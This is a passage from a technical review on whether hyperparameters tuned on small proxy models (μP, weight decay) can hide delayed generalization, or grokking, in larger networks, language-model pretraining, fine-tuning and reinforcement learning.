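Kosson and colleagues explain it by comparing the size of each weight change with the size of the weights. At first the weights are random, so a layer's input lines up much more closely with a weight change than with the weights, and this mismatch grows with width. Wide networks therefore need relatively smaller weight changes to keep the effect of each step on the layer's output the same, and μP provides them. But after a short time the mismatch largely disappears at all widths, so wide and narrow networks then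 need weight changes of about the same relative size.

By that stage, the relative size of the changes depends on weight decay. Gradient updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. The size of each change relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. In a network 16 times as wide, μP with standard weight decay cuts this relative size to a quarter, so the network learns too slowly for the rest of the run. Independent weight decay multiplies λ by 16, which keeps the relative size the same.

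On this account, μP's lower learning rate helps mainly at the start of training, and Kosson and colleagues found that a longer or stronger warmup could largely replace it. They also describe weight decay in deep learning as mainly a second learning rate rather than a way to prevent overfitting. In many grokking experiments, weight decay moves a network from memorized answers to a general solution. Someone who tunes λ as a learning rate isn't trying to cause that change, but their choice could still affect how long it takes.

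### How well the methods work in larger models

Zhou and colleagues compared fitting and μTransfer in mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. For μTransfer, they tuned the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights on a 2-billion-parameter proxy and adjusted weight decay and the horizon using recent rules. For fitting, they used their formula to calculate a single learning rate for the whole model. At both sizes, the models with the fitted learning rate did better on two sets of exam-style questions, one in English and one in Chinese. At 12 billion parameters, the fitted model led throughout training.

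This is some of the best evidence against relying on μTransfer alone, but it doesn't compare the two principles on equal terms. The formula used four model sizes, the largest of which was close to the 4-billion-parameter target, while μTransfer used one smaller proxy. Adapting μP to mixture-of-experts models also requires extra choices. Jiang and colleagues derived rules for these models and tested them by sweeping the learning rate and initialization scale at sizes from 20 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The best values stayed roughly constant across sizes, but the runs lasted only 2,000 steps. If Kosson and colleagues are right that μP's assumptions hold only early in training, short runs may make transfer look more reliable than it is in long ones.

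Jiang and colleagues also limited the transfer to models that activate the same fraction of their experts for each token. Changing that fraction changes how much of each batch an expert processes, so they do not expect the best settings to carry over. A developer whose small model differs from the large one in more than size may therefore end up with a learning rate that doesn't suit the task.

To compare transfer methods more precisely, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, describe the loss near the best learning rate as

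L(ν, n) ≈ L*(n) + ½H(n)(ν − ν*(n))²

Here n is the width, ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, ν* is its best value, L* is the lowest loss, and H measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of ν*. An error of 1 in ν means the learning rate is double or half its best value, and doubling the error quadruples the penalty. They judge a method by how well the formula fits the losses, whether wider models become more or less sensitive to errors, and how low a loss the method reaches at large widths.

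Sensitivity to the learning rate matters because no method predicts the best value exactly. Kalra and Barkeshli rescaled the losses and learning rates by how much each was still changing with width. In these units, the curvature for μP fell in proportion to n^(−2.64) in one set of runs, where n is the width, so doubling the width made the loss about six times less sensitive. Weight decay made the formula fit better, but when the amount of training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, weight decay also made wider models less tolerant of errors in the learning rate.

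They then tested which part of μP produces its benefit. μP differs from their version of the standard setup in four ways, and they trained models with all 16 combinations of these changes. Raising the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, gave almost the whole benefit by itself. The standard version had set this rate too low in wide models, which destabilized training.

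Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rates for the embedding and three other parts of the model, but the results were little better than with the best single rate. This conflicts less than it seems to with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding, because Zhou and colleagues first tuned the single rate at each size, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli tested a fixed rule that lowered the embedding's rate as the model grew. The benefit of separate settings may also depend on scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave 13 kinds of module their own settings, and at 50 million parameters a model with one shared group of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. In their largest run, the factor was about 1.3.

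### What a large run inherits from its proxies

Hyperparameter transfer can let selection act on the largest runs even when a developer trains only one large model. The developer sweeps many learning rates on small proxy models, then copies or extrapolates the best one to the large run. If configurations that generalize late lose on the proxies, their settings never reach the large run.

But this reply applies only to the settings that developers choose using the proxies. Bjorck and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1, the value used for GPT-3, and Zhou and colleagues also fixed it at 0.1 in the runs behind their formula. A developer who followed either procedure would choose the learning rate by comparing candidates but take weight decay from convention. These sweeps did not compare 0.1 with other values, though it may well be a good one.

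The reply also assumes that if the best setting on the proxies is still best in the large run, that run will generalize as promptly as they did. The studies test whether the best setting stays the same, using final loss or benchmark scores, but not whether the delay does. Bjorck and colleagues came closer to the conditions for grokking in runs that made several passes over a fixed set of 25 billion tokens, but they used those runs to check how the best learning rate changed with the horizon.

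In the two-weight model, a power law fitted to the best weight decays for budgets of 1,000 and 10,000 steps predicts 0.0009 for 100,000 steps, close to the true best value of 0.0008. The transfer succeeds by the standard of these studies, but the best run at the longest budget takes almost 50 times as many steps to generalize as the best run at the shortest.

For ordinary pretraining, judging transfer by loss may be good enough. The derivation by Shulgin and colleagues in effect assumes unlimited data, which rules out delayed generalization, and they state that their results "do not cover statistical generalization". They add that researchers often ignore the distinction between optimization and generalization because, with few passes over the data, better optimization usually comes with better performance on later tasks. With many passes over a small dataset, the learning rate that gives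 the lowest training loss may be of little use for predicting when the model will generalize.

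## Whether a delay absent in a small model can appear in a large one

A proxy model that shows no delay during tuning has generalized at least as soon as it fitted its training data. Both times can change with model size, so a delay could appear in the large run because the larger network fits the same data much sooner, or because the transferred settings make it generalize much later. A sweep on the proxy would not reveal either. Experiments on small transformers support the first possibility. The second is an inference from how μP and AdamW treat the weights.

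### Larger networks memorize sooner

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo a prime, with half of each division table as training data. Their main sweep covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds at each size. They used the same learning rate, weight decay and other settings at every width.

Song and Ye tested whether grokking begins once a network is large enough to store its whole training set. They found that networks with more capacity than this often still generalized without a delay. To measure capacity, they trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and found that it grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the 6,328 training answers contain at most about 43,300 bits, so storing them takes roughly 55,000 parameters.

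Song and Ye therefore compared how quickly a network memorizes with how quickly it generalizes. Memorization time is the number of epochs the network needs to reach 99 percent training accuracy on random data with the same information content as the division examples. Generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99 percent validation accuracy on division.

The smallest networks underfitted, doing badly on both training and validation data for the whole run. Medium-sized networks generalized immediately, because they learned to divide in fewer epochs than they would have needed to memorize the answers. The largest networks fitted the training data first and generalized afterwards. Memorization time fell much more steeply with size than generalization time, and delays began near the size at which the two were equal.

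Memorization time depended mainly on how full the network would be after storing the data. With f as the information in the dataset divided by the network's capacity, the fitted formula is

memorization time ≈ 12.07 e^(11.11f) epochs

The next table applies it to division modulo 113 and assumes that generalization takes 100 epochs at every size.

| f | Parameters | Memorization time (epochs) | Delay if generalization takes 100 epochs |
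|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184,000 | 340 | None |
| 0.2 | 276,000 | 111 | None |
| 0.1 | 552,000 | 37 | 63 |
| 0.03 | 1,840,000 | 17 | 83 |

The smaller network, with 184,000 parameters, shows no delay on this task. A network with ten times as many parameters memorizes the same data about 20 times sooner and generalizes after a delay of 83 epochs. A developer who tuned the smaller network would have seen no sign of this delay.

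Direct measurements show a similar speed-up. In two runs at each width, on random data of the size used for modulus 113, networks of width 64 took 814 epochs on average to memorize the data, while networks of width 216, with about ten times the parameters, took 17. The formula is less reliable for networks that can barely hold the data, because the fit leaves out runs that did not finish within 5,000 epochs. At f = 0.486 it gives about 2,700 epochs, but two longer runs needed 10,416 and 11,724.

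The assumption of a constant 100 epochs matters more. Song and Ye also fitted a formula in which generalization time is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.11. By that formula, a network with ten times as many parameters would generalize after about 8 epochs instead of 100, with no delay. However, the fit used only networks with f above 0.22, most of them smaller than those in the table. In single runs at widths from 64 to 512, the parameter count rose 58-fold, while the fitted trend in generalization time fell by only about a fifth. The run at width 128 reached 99 percent training accuracy at about epoch 55 and 99 percent validation accuracy at about epoch 95. A constant 100 epochs is therefore a reasonable approximation for the larger networks, though one seed per width is weak evidence.

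### How well the crossing predicts the first delays

Song and Ye count grokking as starting at the smallest model size where all ten seeds show a delay. A delay of one epoch is enough, so their "grokking" includes much milder cases than the long plateau that Power and colleagues reported. Across the ten primes, the size at the crossing had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began, and it predicted that size better than storage capacity alone did.

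But grokking consistently began at a smaller size than predicted, in networks with about 32 percent fewer parameters than at the crossing. For modulus 113, networks of width 62 already had delays of at least two epochs in every seed, although the formula gives a memorization time of more than 1,000 epochs at that size. A likely reason is that division answers, unlike random ones, follow a pattern, so the network can fit them sooner. If so, memorization time on random data overestimates the fitting time that matters for the delay.

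The size at which delays begin also depends on how researchers measure training accuracy. Song and Ye measured it with dropout on, which lowers the score. When accuracy was measured with dropout off, memorization was 2 to 14 times faster, with the biggest difference in narrow networks. By that measure, delays would probably begin at smaller sizes.

Many repeats of the comparison with other settings and operations were inconclusive, because the networks did not reach the accuracy thresholds in time or the two curves never crossed within the range tested.

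| What varied | Cases with both sizes identified | Rank correlation | How far the first delays fell below the crossing (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime only (main sweep) | 10 of 10 | 0.99 | 32% |
| Weight decay, 0 to 3 | 19 of 42 | 0.81 | 63% |
| Learning rate, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 6 of 25 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Share of the table used for training, 30% to 70% | 14 of 25 | 0.98 | 43% |
| Initialization scale, 0.5 to 2 | 5 of 15 | 0.70 | 27% |
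| Number of layers, 2 to 10 | 2 of 25 | Too few cases | Too few cases |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 59% |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 60% |

The predicted order of the sizes is usually right, but the gap between prediction and observation changes with the settings. A developer could not use a crossing measured at one weight decay to predict where delays begin at another. Four of the six usable cases for the learning rate came from a single rate, so the perfect correlation there is weak evidence about the rest of the range.

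### Larger tables

The fitted formulas for memorization and generalization time also predict that, for primes above about 168, no network size would grok in every seed. The 95 percent interval for this cutoff is wide, from 149 to 193. Song and Ye then trained networks on larger tables. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, no size they sampled had a delay in all ten seeds. For 173, 181 and 191, five of the sizes did, so the cutoff is only approximate.

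The largest network trained at the prime 197 had about 10 million parameters, enough to store more than 50 times the information in its training data, yet it generalized without delay on at least one seed. Ample capacity therefore doesn't reliably produce a delay. Many runs at these primes did have short delays, however. At 197 and width 316, eight of the ten seeds were delayed by one or two epochs.

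Reducing the training data brought the delays back. When Song and Ye trained on 40 percent of the table for 197 instead of 50 percent, all five seeds showed a delay at about 760,000 parameters and above. With 25 percent, they all did from about 110,000 parameters. The model size at which a delay appears depends strongly on the amount of data, so a proxy trained on a different share of the data could be misleading even if its settings transferred perfectly.

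### A delay without later generalization

In the table for modulus 113, the largest and smallest networks both take 100 epochs to generalize. The delay appears in the largest only because it fits its training data sooner. A developer who compared the networks' validation accuracy at a fixed epoch would not notice the delay, and a sweep on the large network itself would give them no reason to discard the configuration.

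This limits how worrying such a delay is, since it cannot be longer than the total time to generalize. Some of the longer delays that Song and Ye report lasted tens of epochs, whereas Power and colleagues' division run took about 110,000. However, training accuracy becomes less informative in the larger network, because it stops changing while the network is still improving on unseen problems. Someone who used the proxy to decide when training was finished might stop the large run too soon.

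Song and Ye did not tune a proxy or transfer its settings. Under μP, going from width 64 to width 216 would divide the learning rate of the hidden layers by about 3.4, which could slow memorization. In a similar test at width 216, they cut the learning rate of every layer from 0.001 to 0.0003, and the average memorization time rose from 17 epochs to 42. This is still much shorter than the 814 epochs at width 64, so transferring the learning rate would probably remove only part of the speed-up.

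### How μP could slow weight decay

Transferred settings could also make a wide network generalize later, if generalization requires its weights to shrink first, as in the two-weight model. μP lowers the learning rate η of the hidden layers as width grows, so standard AdamW with the same λ shrinks their weights more slowly.

Suppose the proxy uses η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values in Song and Ye's main sweep, and the developer makes the network 16 times as wide. The last column gives 1/(ηλ), the number of steps weight decay alone would take to shrink a weight to about 37 percent of its original size.

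| Network | η in hidden layers | λ | Steps, 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 16 times as wide, standard weight decay | 0.0000625 | 1 | 16,000 |
| 16 times as wide, independent weight decay | 0.0000625 | 16 | 1,000 |

With standard weight decay, a process that took 1,000 steps in the proxy takes 16,000 in the large network. μP is designed to keep the effect of each update on the network's output about the same at every width, so the large network might still fit its training data about as soon as the proxy did. Most of the extra time would then fall between fitting the training data and generalizing. Independent weight decay, which raises λ to compensate for the lower η, avoids this slowdown.

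The 16-fold reduction in ηλ follows from arithmetic, but its effect on generalization time is uncertain. Truong and colleagues found delays inversely proportional to ηλ, which would make the delay 16 times as long, but all of their transformers had a width of 128. In Song and Ye's transformers, generalization time was proportional to λ^(−0.51) across a range of widths, a much weaker dependence than the 1/λ that Liu and colleagues derived in *Omnigrok*. If generalization time is inversely proportional to the square root of ηλ, a network 16 times as wide would need four times as many steps, or 4,000 instead of 1,000.

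A square-root relationship is plausible in networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. The overall size of many weights then matters little compared with their direction, which changes at a rate proportional to √(ηλ) once weight decay and gradient updates balance. If the weights turn steadily towards a general solution, they reach it in a time proportional to 1/√(ηλ). Song and Ye propose this as a possible explanation but have not shown that the weights of their transformers turn steadily. In a simpler network that they trained on modular subtraction, generalization time was proportional to λ^(−0.45) with full normalization and λ^(−0.94) without it.

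The slowdown might also be smaller because μP does not lower the embedding layer's learning rate, so weight decay acts on that layer as fast as it does in the proxy. On arithmetic tasks, part of the change that leads to generalization can happen in the embedding, and that part might not slow down.

Developers would often notice the problem anyway, because the poor learning-rate transfer that Kosson and colleagues found with standard weight decay would show up in the final loss of moderately larger models. *u-μP* (2024) reports the same kind of poor transfer in an ordinary Llama training setup. The paper's fix was to use independent weight decay and remove the trainable parameters from the normalization layers. A developer following this advice would also keep the speed of weight decay constant across widths.

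However, this warning may be missing when a developer trains for many epochs on the same data. *u-μP* attributes the good transfer of language models in *Tensor Programs V* partly to an unusual setup with a constant learning rate and many epochs. The models overfitted, which made validation loss unusable and transfer "misleadingly good". Grokking also usually occurs when a network trains repeatedly on limited data. A developer who judges transfer by training loss could find that the best learning rate transfers well and miss a change in how long the network takes to generalize.

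### Why large language models may escape both effects

Faster memorization causes a delay only if the larger network trains on the same data or not much more. If a developer increases both the data and the number of parameters tenfold, f stays the same, and the formula gives the same memorization time in epochs. At f = 0.3 this is about 340 epochs, so a task that takes 100 epochs to generalize still shows no delay.

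Developers usually train larger language models on more text, often far more than the models could store. One of Kosson and colleagues' models had about 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Suppose each token contains just one bit of information that the model could learn only by memorizing. At 0.785 bits per parameter, f would be about 25, whereas the formula was fitted only up to about 0.5. This calculation is rough because the capacity figure comes from tiny transformers, but a tenfold larger model trained on the same text would still have f well above 1.

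Whether a delay appears also depends on how many times the model sees its data. As f approaches zero, the formula levels off at about 12 epochs, so even a very large network of this kind would need about a dozen passes to memorize its data, more than pretraining usually makes. Language models may memorize in fewer passes, and Song and Ye cite work by Tirumala and colleagues in which larger language models memorized their training text faster. But faster memorization cannot create a delay when training makes only a single pass.

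A delay that appears only at scale is more likely in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning makes repeated passes over small datasets. A developer might choose the number of epochs and the learning rate on a small pretrained model, then use them to train a much larger one on the same few thousand examples. The larger model would have far more capacity for the same data. But a pretrained model already has useful features, so it may generalize sooner than a network that starts from random weights.

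### Wider networks that generalize sooner

In Kataria's sweep, networks four times as wide generalized about 1.5 times sooner, measured from the start of training. He gives no exponent for how the delay itself changes with width, so the result doesn't rule out delays that appear only in larger networks.

A wider network can generalize sooner and still have a longer delay between fitting its training data and generalizing. Suppose a narrow network fits its training data after 340 epochs and generalizes after 100, while a wider one fits after 17 and generalizes after 67. The wider network's delay is 50 epochs, while the narrow network has no delay because it generalizes before it finishes fitting. Kataria's result therefore does not conflict with Song and Ye's. It does count against long delays from this cause, because the delay cannot exceed the total time to generalize, which falls as the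 network gets wider.

Kataria's exponent for width is also uncertain, since it comes from only three widths and ranges from −0.19 to −0.29 depending on the accuracy threshold. Kataria did not use μP's lower learning rates for wider networks, so his sweep does not test whether slower weight decay postpones generalization.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, varied the width of transformers trained on division modulo 97 and reported what they called model-wise grokking. They typically trained for 400,000 steps, then compared networks of different widths at the same step. As width increased, test loss fell at first, rose sharply near the size at which the network could just fit its training data, and fell again in larger networks. Training performance therefore became good at a much smaller width than test performance did, much as it becomes good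 earlier in training in ordinary grokking.

Davies and colleagues propose that networks learn different kinds of patterns at different speeds. In their account, a network quickly learns some simple rules that work on unseen data, takes somewhat longer to memorize answers, which don't help on unseen data, and takes longest to learn the general solution. They suggest that a larger network can reach the general solution in a run that leaves a smaller one with memorized answers. Someone comparing final scores across sizes might then conclude that an ability appears suddenly at scale, when the smaller network just needed more training.

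Model-wise grokking could also lead a developer who tunes on a proxy to reject settings that would have worked well in the large run, the opposite of the mistake considered so far. A proxy of intermediate size might memorize and fail to generalize within its budget, while a larger network with the same settings succeeds. Davies and colleagues connect their work to AI safety by noting that developers may need to be certain a model is safe before they scale it beyond their control. Errors in either direction make small models a less reliable basis for that judgement.

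Song and Ye set weight decay λ to 1 in their main sweep, while Davies and colleagues typically used 0.00001 with the same learning rate of 0.001. At the lower value, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by only 0.4 percent in 400,000 steps, so the networks that generalized in that time cannot have depended on weight decay to shrink their weights substantially. This weakens the inference about μP, since at least in this setup a network can generalize in far fewer than 1/(ηλ) steps.

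### A direct test

A direct test would tune a small proxy model, transfer its hyperparameters to a larger one, and measure the delay in both. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Researchers could test whether a delay absent in a small model appears in a large one by training networks on division modulo 113. They might start with a network of width 64, sweep learning rate and weight decay, and choose the configuration with the best validation score at the end of a fixed budget. They would then use μP to transfer that configuration to two networks of width 1,024, one with standard weight decay and one with independent weight decay. If slower weight decay postpones generalization, only the network with standard weight decay should generalize later than the small one. If faster memorization is enough to create a delay, both large networks should fit their training data before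 they generalize.

Researchers would also need a small sweep at width 1,024 to tell whether a delay came from the transferred settings or would have occurred with any reasonable settings at that size. They should report the time to fit the training data and the time to generalize separately, since the delay alone does not show which one changed. At least ten seeds would be sensible, because when Song and Ye used five instead of ten, 76 of 1,736 combinations of size and prime switched between having a delay in every seed and not.

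The researchers would have to increase the training set along with the network to test whether more data prevents the delay. Modular division is poorly suited to this because the table for a given prime is finite, and a larger prime changes the task. Sparse parity is a better fit because its supply of examples is nearly unlimited. But Truong and colleagues' transformers learned it without any delay in all 15 runs, so the researchers would first need to find a version of the task in which small training sets produce a delay.

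## Delays in abilities that the tuning score does not measure

Even if a developer could run the sweep directly on the largest model, it would compare configurations by a single score. For language models, this is usually the aggregate loss, the average prediction error over all the validation text. If an ability hardly affects this average, the sweep could select a configuration in which that ability develops late.

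### An ability that affects one token in 10,000

Suppose an ability helps a model predict one token in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3.0 to 0.5. The aggregate loss falls by

(3.0 − 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.00025

This difference in loss is about a tenth of the 0.003 gap between the best loss in Topollai and Choromanska's experiments and the loss from a good fitted rule for choosing the warmup. A sweep could select a configuration that lacks eleven such abilities if its loss on the rest of the text is 0.003 lower.

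The same change is obvious in the loss on the affected tokens alone. A validation set of 10 million tokens contains about 1,000 of them, and their average loss drops by five-sixths. But developers have to think of the ability before they can pick out its tokens. They add benchmarks to the score for the skills they care about, so rare skills that nobody thought to test remain unmeasured. A more common ability that affects one token in 100 would change the overall loss by 0.025, which is enough to decide the outcome of many sweeps.

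An ability that appears late in training shows delayed generalization only if the model had already fitted the relevant training data. A model that has seen few relevant examples may instead do equally badly on those and on new ones. In pretraining, these two cases are hard to tell apart because no ability has its own training set.

### Late grammar in small language models

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, approximated the missing training set. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50 percent.

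Each pair has a critical phrase, the shortest stretch of words that contains the error and the context needed to judge it. In this example, the two versions of the phrase are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the model's training text. Exposed pairs served as a proxy for training data, and all other pairs as a proxy for validation data. The delay is the number of steps between the model reaching 80 percent accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80 percent on the unexposed ones.

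They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Grammatical pattern | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in each run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
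| Subject and verb, first set | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences opening with "There is" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

To check that the delays did not come from group size, they randomly reassigned the pairs 1,000 times while keeping the sizes fixed. For five of the six patterns, random groups seldom produced a delay as long as the real one in at least two runs. The second determiner set showed no delay, and they left it out of the later analysis.

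These six patterns are a small selection of the 67 in BLiMP. Muckatira and colleagues dropped patterns that the model learned almost at once or never learned, and patterns that had no usable critical phrase or too few exposed pairs. They also dropped patterns whose unexposed pairs had not reached 80 percent by step 2,000, which may have removed the longest delays. The results therefore don't show how common delays are across grammar or how long they can get.

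Word frequency could explain at least part of the delay. Phrases that appear in web text tend to contain common words, and a model needs more text to learn whether a rare noun is singular, even if it memorizes no phrases. The random groups do not rule this out because they mix common and rare words. Comparing exposed and unexposed pairs with equally common words would be a better test. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase first appeared near the end of the run, so a correct answer on an exposed pair is weak evidence that the model had memorized it.

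The result also falls well short of grokking as Power and colleagues described it, because the model was not near-perfect on exposed pairs when the delay began and had usually begun to improve on unexposed pairs before the delay ended. Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking, and they point out that the model may have been trained on other sentences that use the same grammatical rule.

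The smallest model reached 80 percent on unexposed pairs sooner than the largest on most patterns, perhaps because its limited capacity made it learn general patterns early. But the largest model trained at half the learning rate, which could also have slowed it down.

Several internal changes accompanied the delay. Most of the drop in the number of bits the model needed to encode the unexposed critical phrases happened during this period, but the model was improving quickly at everything then, and its training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600. Changes in attention provide more specific evidence. For the first determiner set, one head's attention weight from the noun to the determiner ("this") rose by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For subjects and verbs, the largest increases were in other heads and later layers. For most patterns, the difference between the model's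 internal states for a correct and an incorrect sentence also became better at predicting which unexposed sentences were correct.

### Late benchmark gains in a larger model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, an openly released mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, trained for roughly one pass over its pretraining data. They compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints using training texts and benchmark questions from mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

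They counted a text as memorized from the first checkpoint t at which, there and at every later checkpoint,

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ 0.05

where ℓ is the loss on that text and T is the final checkpoint. They set the threshold ε separately for each subject so that 20 to 25 percent of the texts qualified before the end. A benchmark question counted as learned from the checkpoint after which the model almost always answered it correctly. They then grouped texts and questions by these times and paired the groups whose contents were most alike.

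Li, Fan and Zhou present four mathematics pairs in which the model began to answer the questions correctly long after its loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model memorized later. Delays also differed between subjects. Benchmark scores in mathematics and code rose sharply only after the model had memorized many more texts than it needed for common sense or chemistry. Li, Fan and Zhou call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different parts of the data.

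Their definition of memorization differs greatly from the original one. In a single pass, the loss on a text can become low before the model has seen that text, and they acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalization. The delay is also between two different tasks, because they compare predicting the words on a mathematics page with solving a mathematics problem, which is harder. A model could master the first task long before the second even if it performed equally well on problems it had seen and problems it hadn't.

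Grouping questions by the checkpoint at which a model first answers them reliably also makes the gains look more sudden. Accuracy on each group will jump at its checkpoint, even if overall performance rises smoothly. Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li, Fan and Zhou briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so it is unclear whether the late gains came from pretraining alone.

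Their more original contribution is two measures based on routing. At each layer, OLMoE sends a text mostly to a few experts, and the sequence of experts forms the text's pathway. The first measure is the edit distance between two pathways, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The second is how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next. After the model had memorized a group of texts, their pathways grew more alike and changed more smoothly between layers, even though the loss on those texts had stopped falling. Pathways for mathematics did not grow steadily closer to those for code, so pathways were not becoming more alike across all texts.

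Across checkpoints, the correlation between edit distance and benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four subjects. For training loss, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, though it would be strongly negative if loss were a useful guide to accuracy. But there were at most ten checkpoints, and any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with a steadily improving score. The measures would be valuable if they proved reliable, because they need no test questions and might reveal progress on abilities nobody had thought to test. So far, Li, Fan and Zhou have checked them only against known benchmarks.

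### Fine-tuning on repeated data

Fine-tuning comes closer than pretraining to the conditions in which small networks grok. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to teach them to reason. They fixed training at 51,200 steps and varied how many different solutions the model saw. The table gives results for Olmo3-7B, with accuracy averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

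| Solutions | Passes | Training tokens predicted correctly | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 100% | 38.8% |
| 400 | 128 | 100% | 38.4% |

Benchmark accuracy improved while the loss on held-out solutions got worse. A developer who tuned the number of passes on validation loss would have rejected the more accurate models, so even in ordinary fine-tuning, the tuning score can favor models that are worse at what the developer wants. Part of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed only 24 percent of them after one pass, compared with about 89 percent after 32 passes.

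However, the improvement stopped once the model had memorized its training data, which is when the delay in a grokking run would begin. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, got worse with further repetition, falling from 29.1 percent after 8 passes to 12.4 percent after 128. Each row also comes from a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the table can't show whether an ability appeared late within a run.

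Two attempts to produce grokking by training for longer did not succeed. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model for 200 epochs produced no late improvement on validation data. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations got about 98 percent of familiar additions and subtractions right and none of a held-out set. Neither result rules out success with other settings or more time. However, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that when a language model was trained repeatedly on the same data, its performance sometimes declined and then rose again. The paper describes this as reminiscent of grokking but does not settle on an explanation.

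### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The tuning target is usually the reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B this way on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. Before training, the model could not solve the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

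Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model produced none. Training therefore began with partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model could eventually solve the whole test set when allowed repeated attempts. On a harder family of puzzles, a similar initial phase of partial credit never led to a complete solution.

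Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but success on the training puzzles was also low during the plateau, so the model had nothing to generalize yet. The jump probably happened because the model learns from its successes, and each one makes the next more likely. Their usual training step used 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, that yields about one success every 13 steps, while at 1 percent it yields nearly eight per step. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such plateaus and jumps based on how the reward and its gradient change during training.

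The experiment still supports the objection that a tuning score can miss delayed abilities. Sun and colleagues note that published benchmarks usually average over easy and hard problems, which can hide progress on the few problems a model could not solve before. In a large mixed training set, each hard problem also comes up less often, which delays the model's first success on it. A developer watching the average reward might miss both the plateau and the jump.

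Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found something closer to delayed generalization. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem. Accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. When they trained on a different problem, average benchmark accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

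Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't grokking, because weight decay made almost no difference. The model scored 71.8 percent on one benchmark with the basic training loss alone and 71.4 percent with weight decay added. But Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without any weight decay, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A better reason to distinguish this from grokking is that the benchmark scores had already risen a great deal before training accuracy levelled off, and the later gains were gradual. The original model could also do all of the first training problem except the final cube root.

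The late gains depended on a term that rewards varied answers. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. Someone who tuned this setting on training accuracy would have missed its effect, because training accuracy reached its ceiling with or without the term.

### Whether good settings speed up every ability

Tuning might also shorten delays in abilities that no one measures. The learning rate η and weight decay λ act on the whole network, so settings that speed up generalization on measured tasks may also speed it up on others. If ability i takes k_i/(ηλ) steps to generalize, where k_i depends on the ability, doubling ηλ halves the number of steps for every ability.

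*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) provides the most direct support. Xu trained one small transformer on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with a separate output layer for each, and varied the weight decay. The table gives the step at which validation accuracy reached 90 percent, averaged over three runs.

| Weight decay λ | Addition | Multiplication |
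|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,133 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 16,200 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 28,267 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 45,067 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 98,833 |
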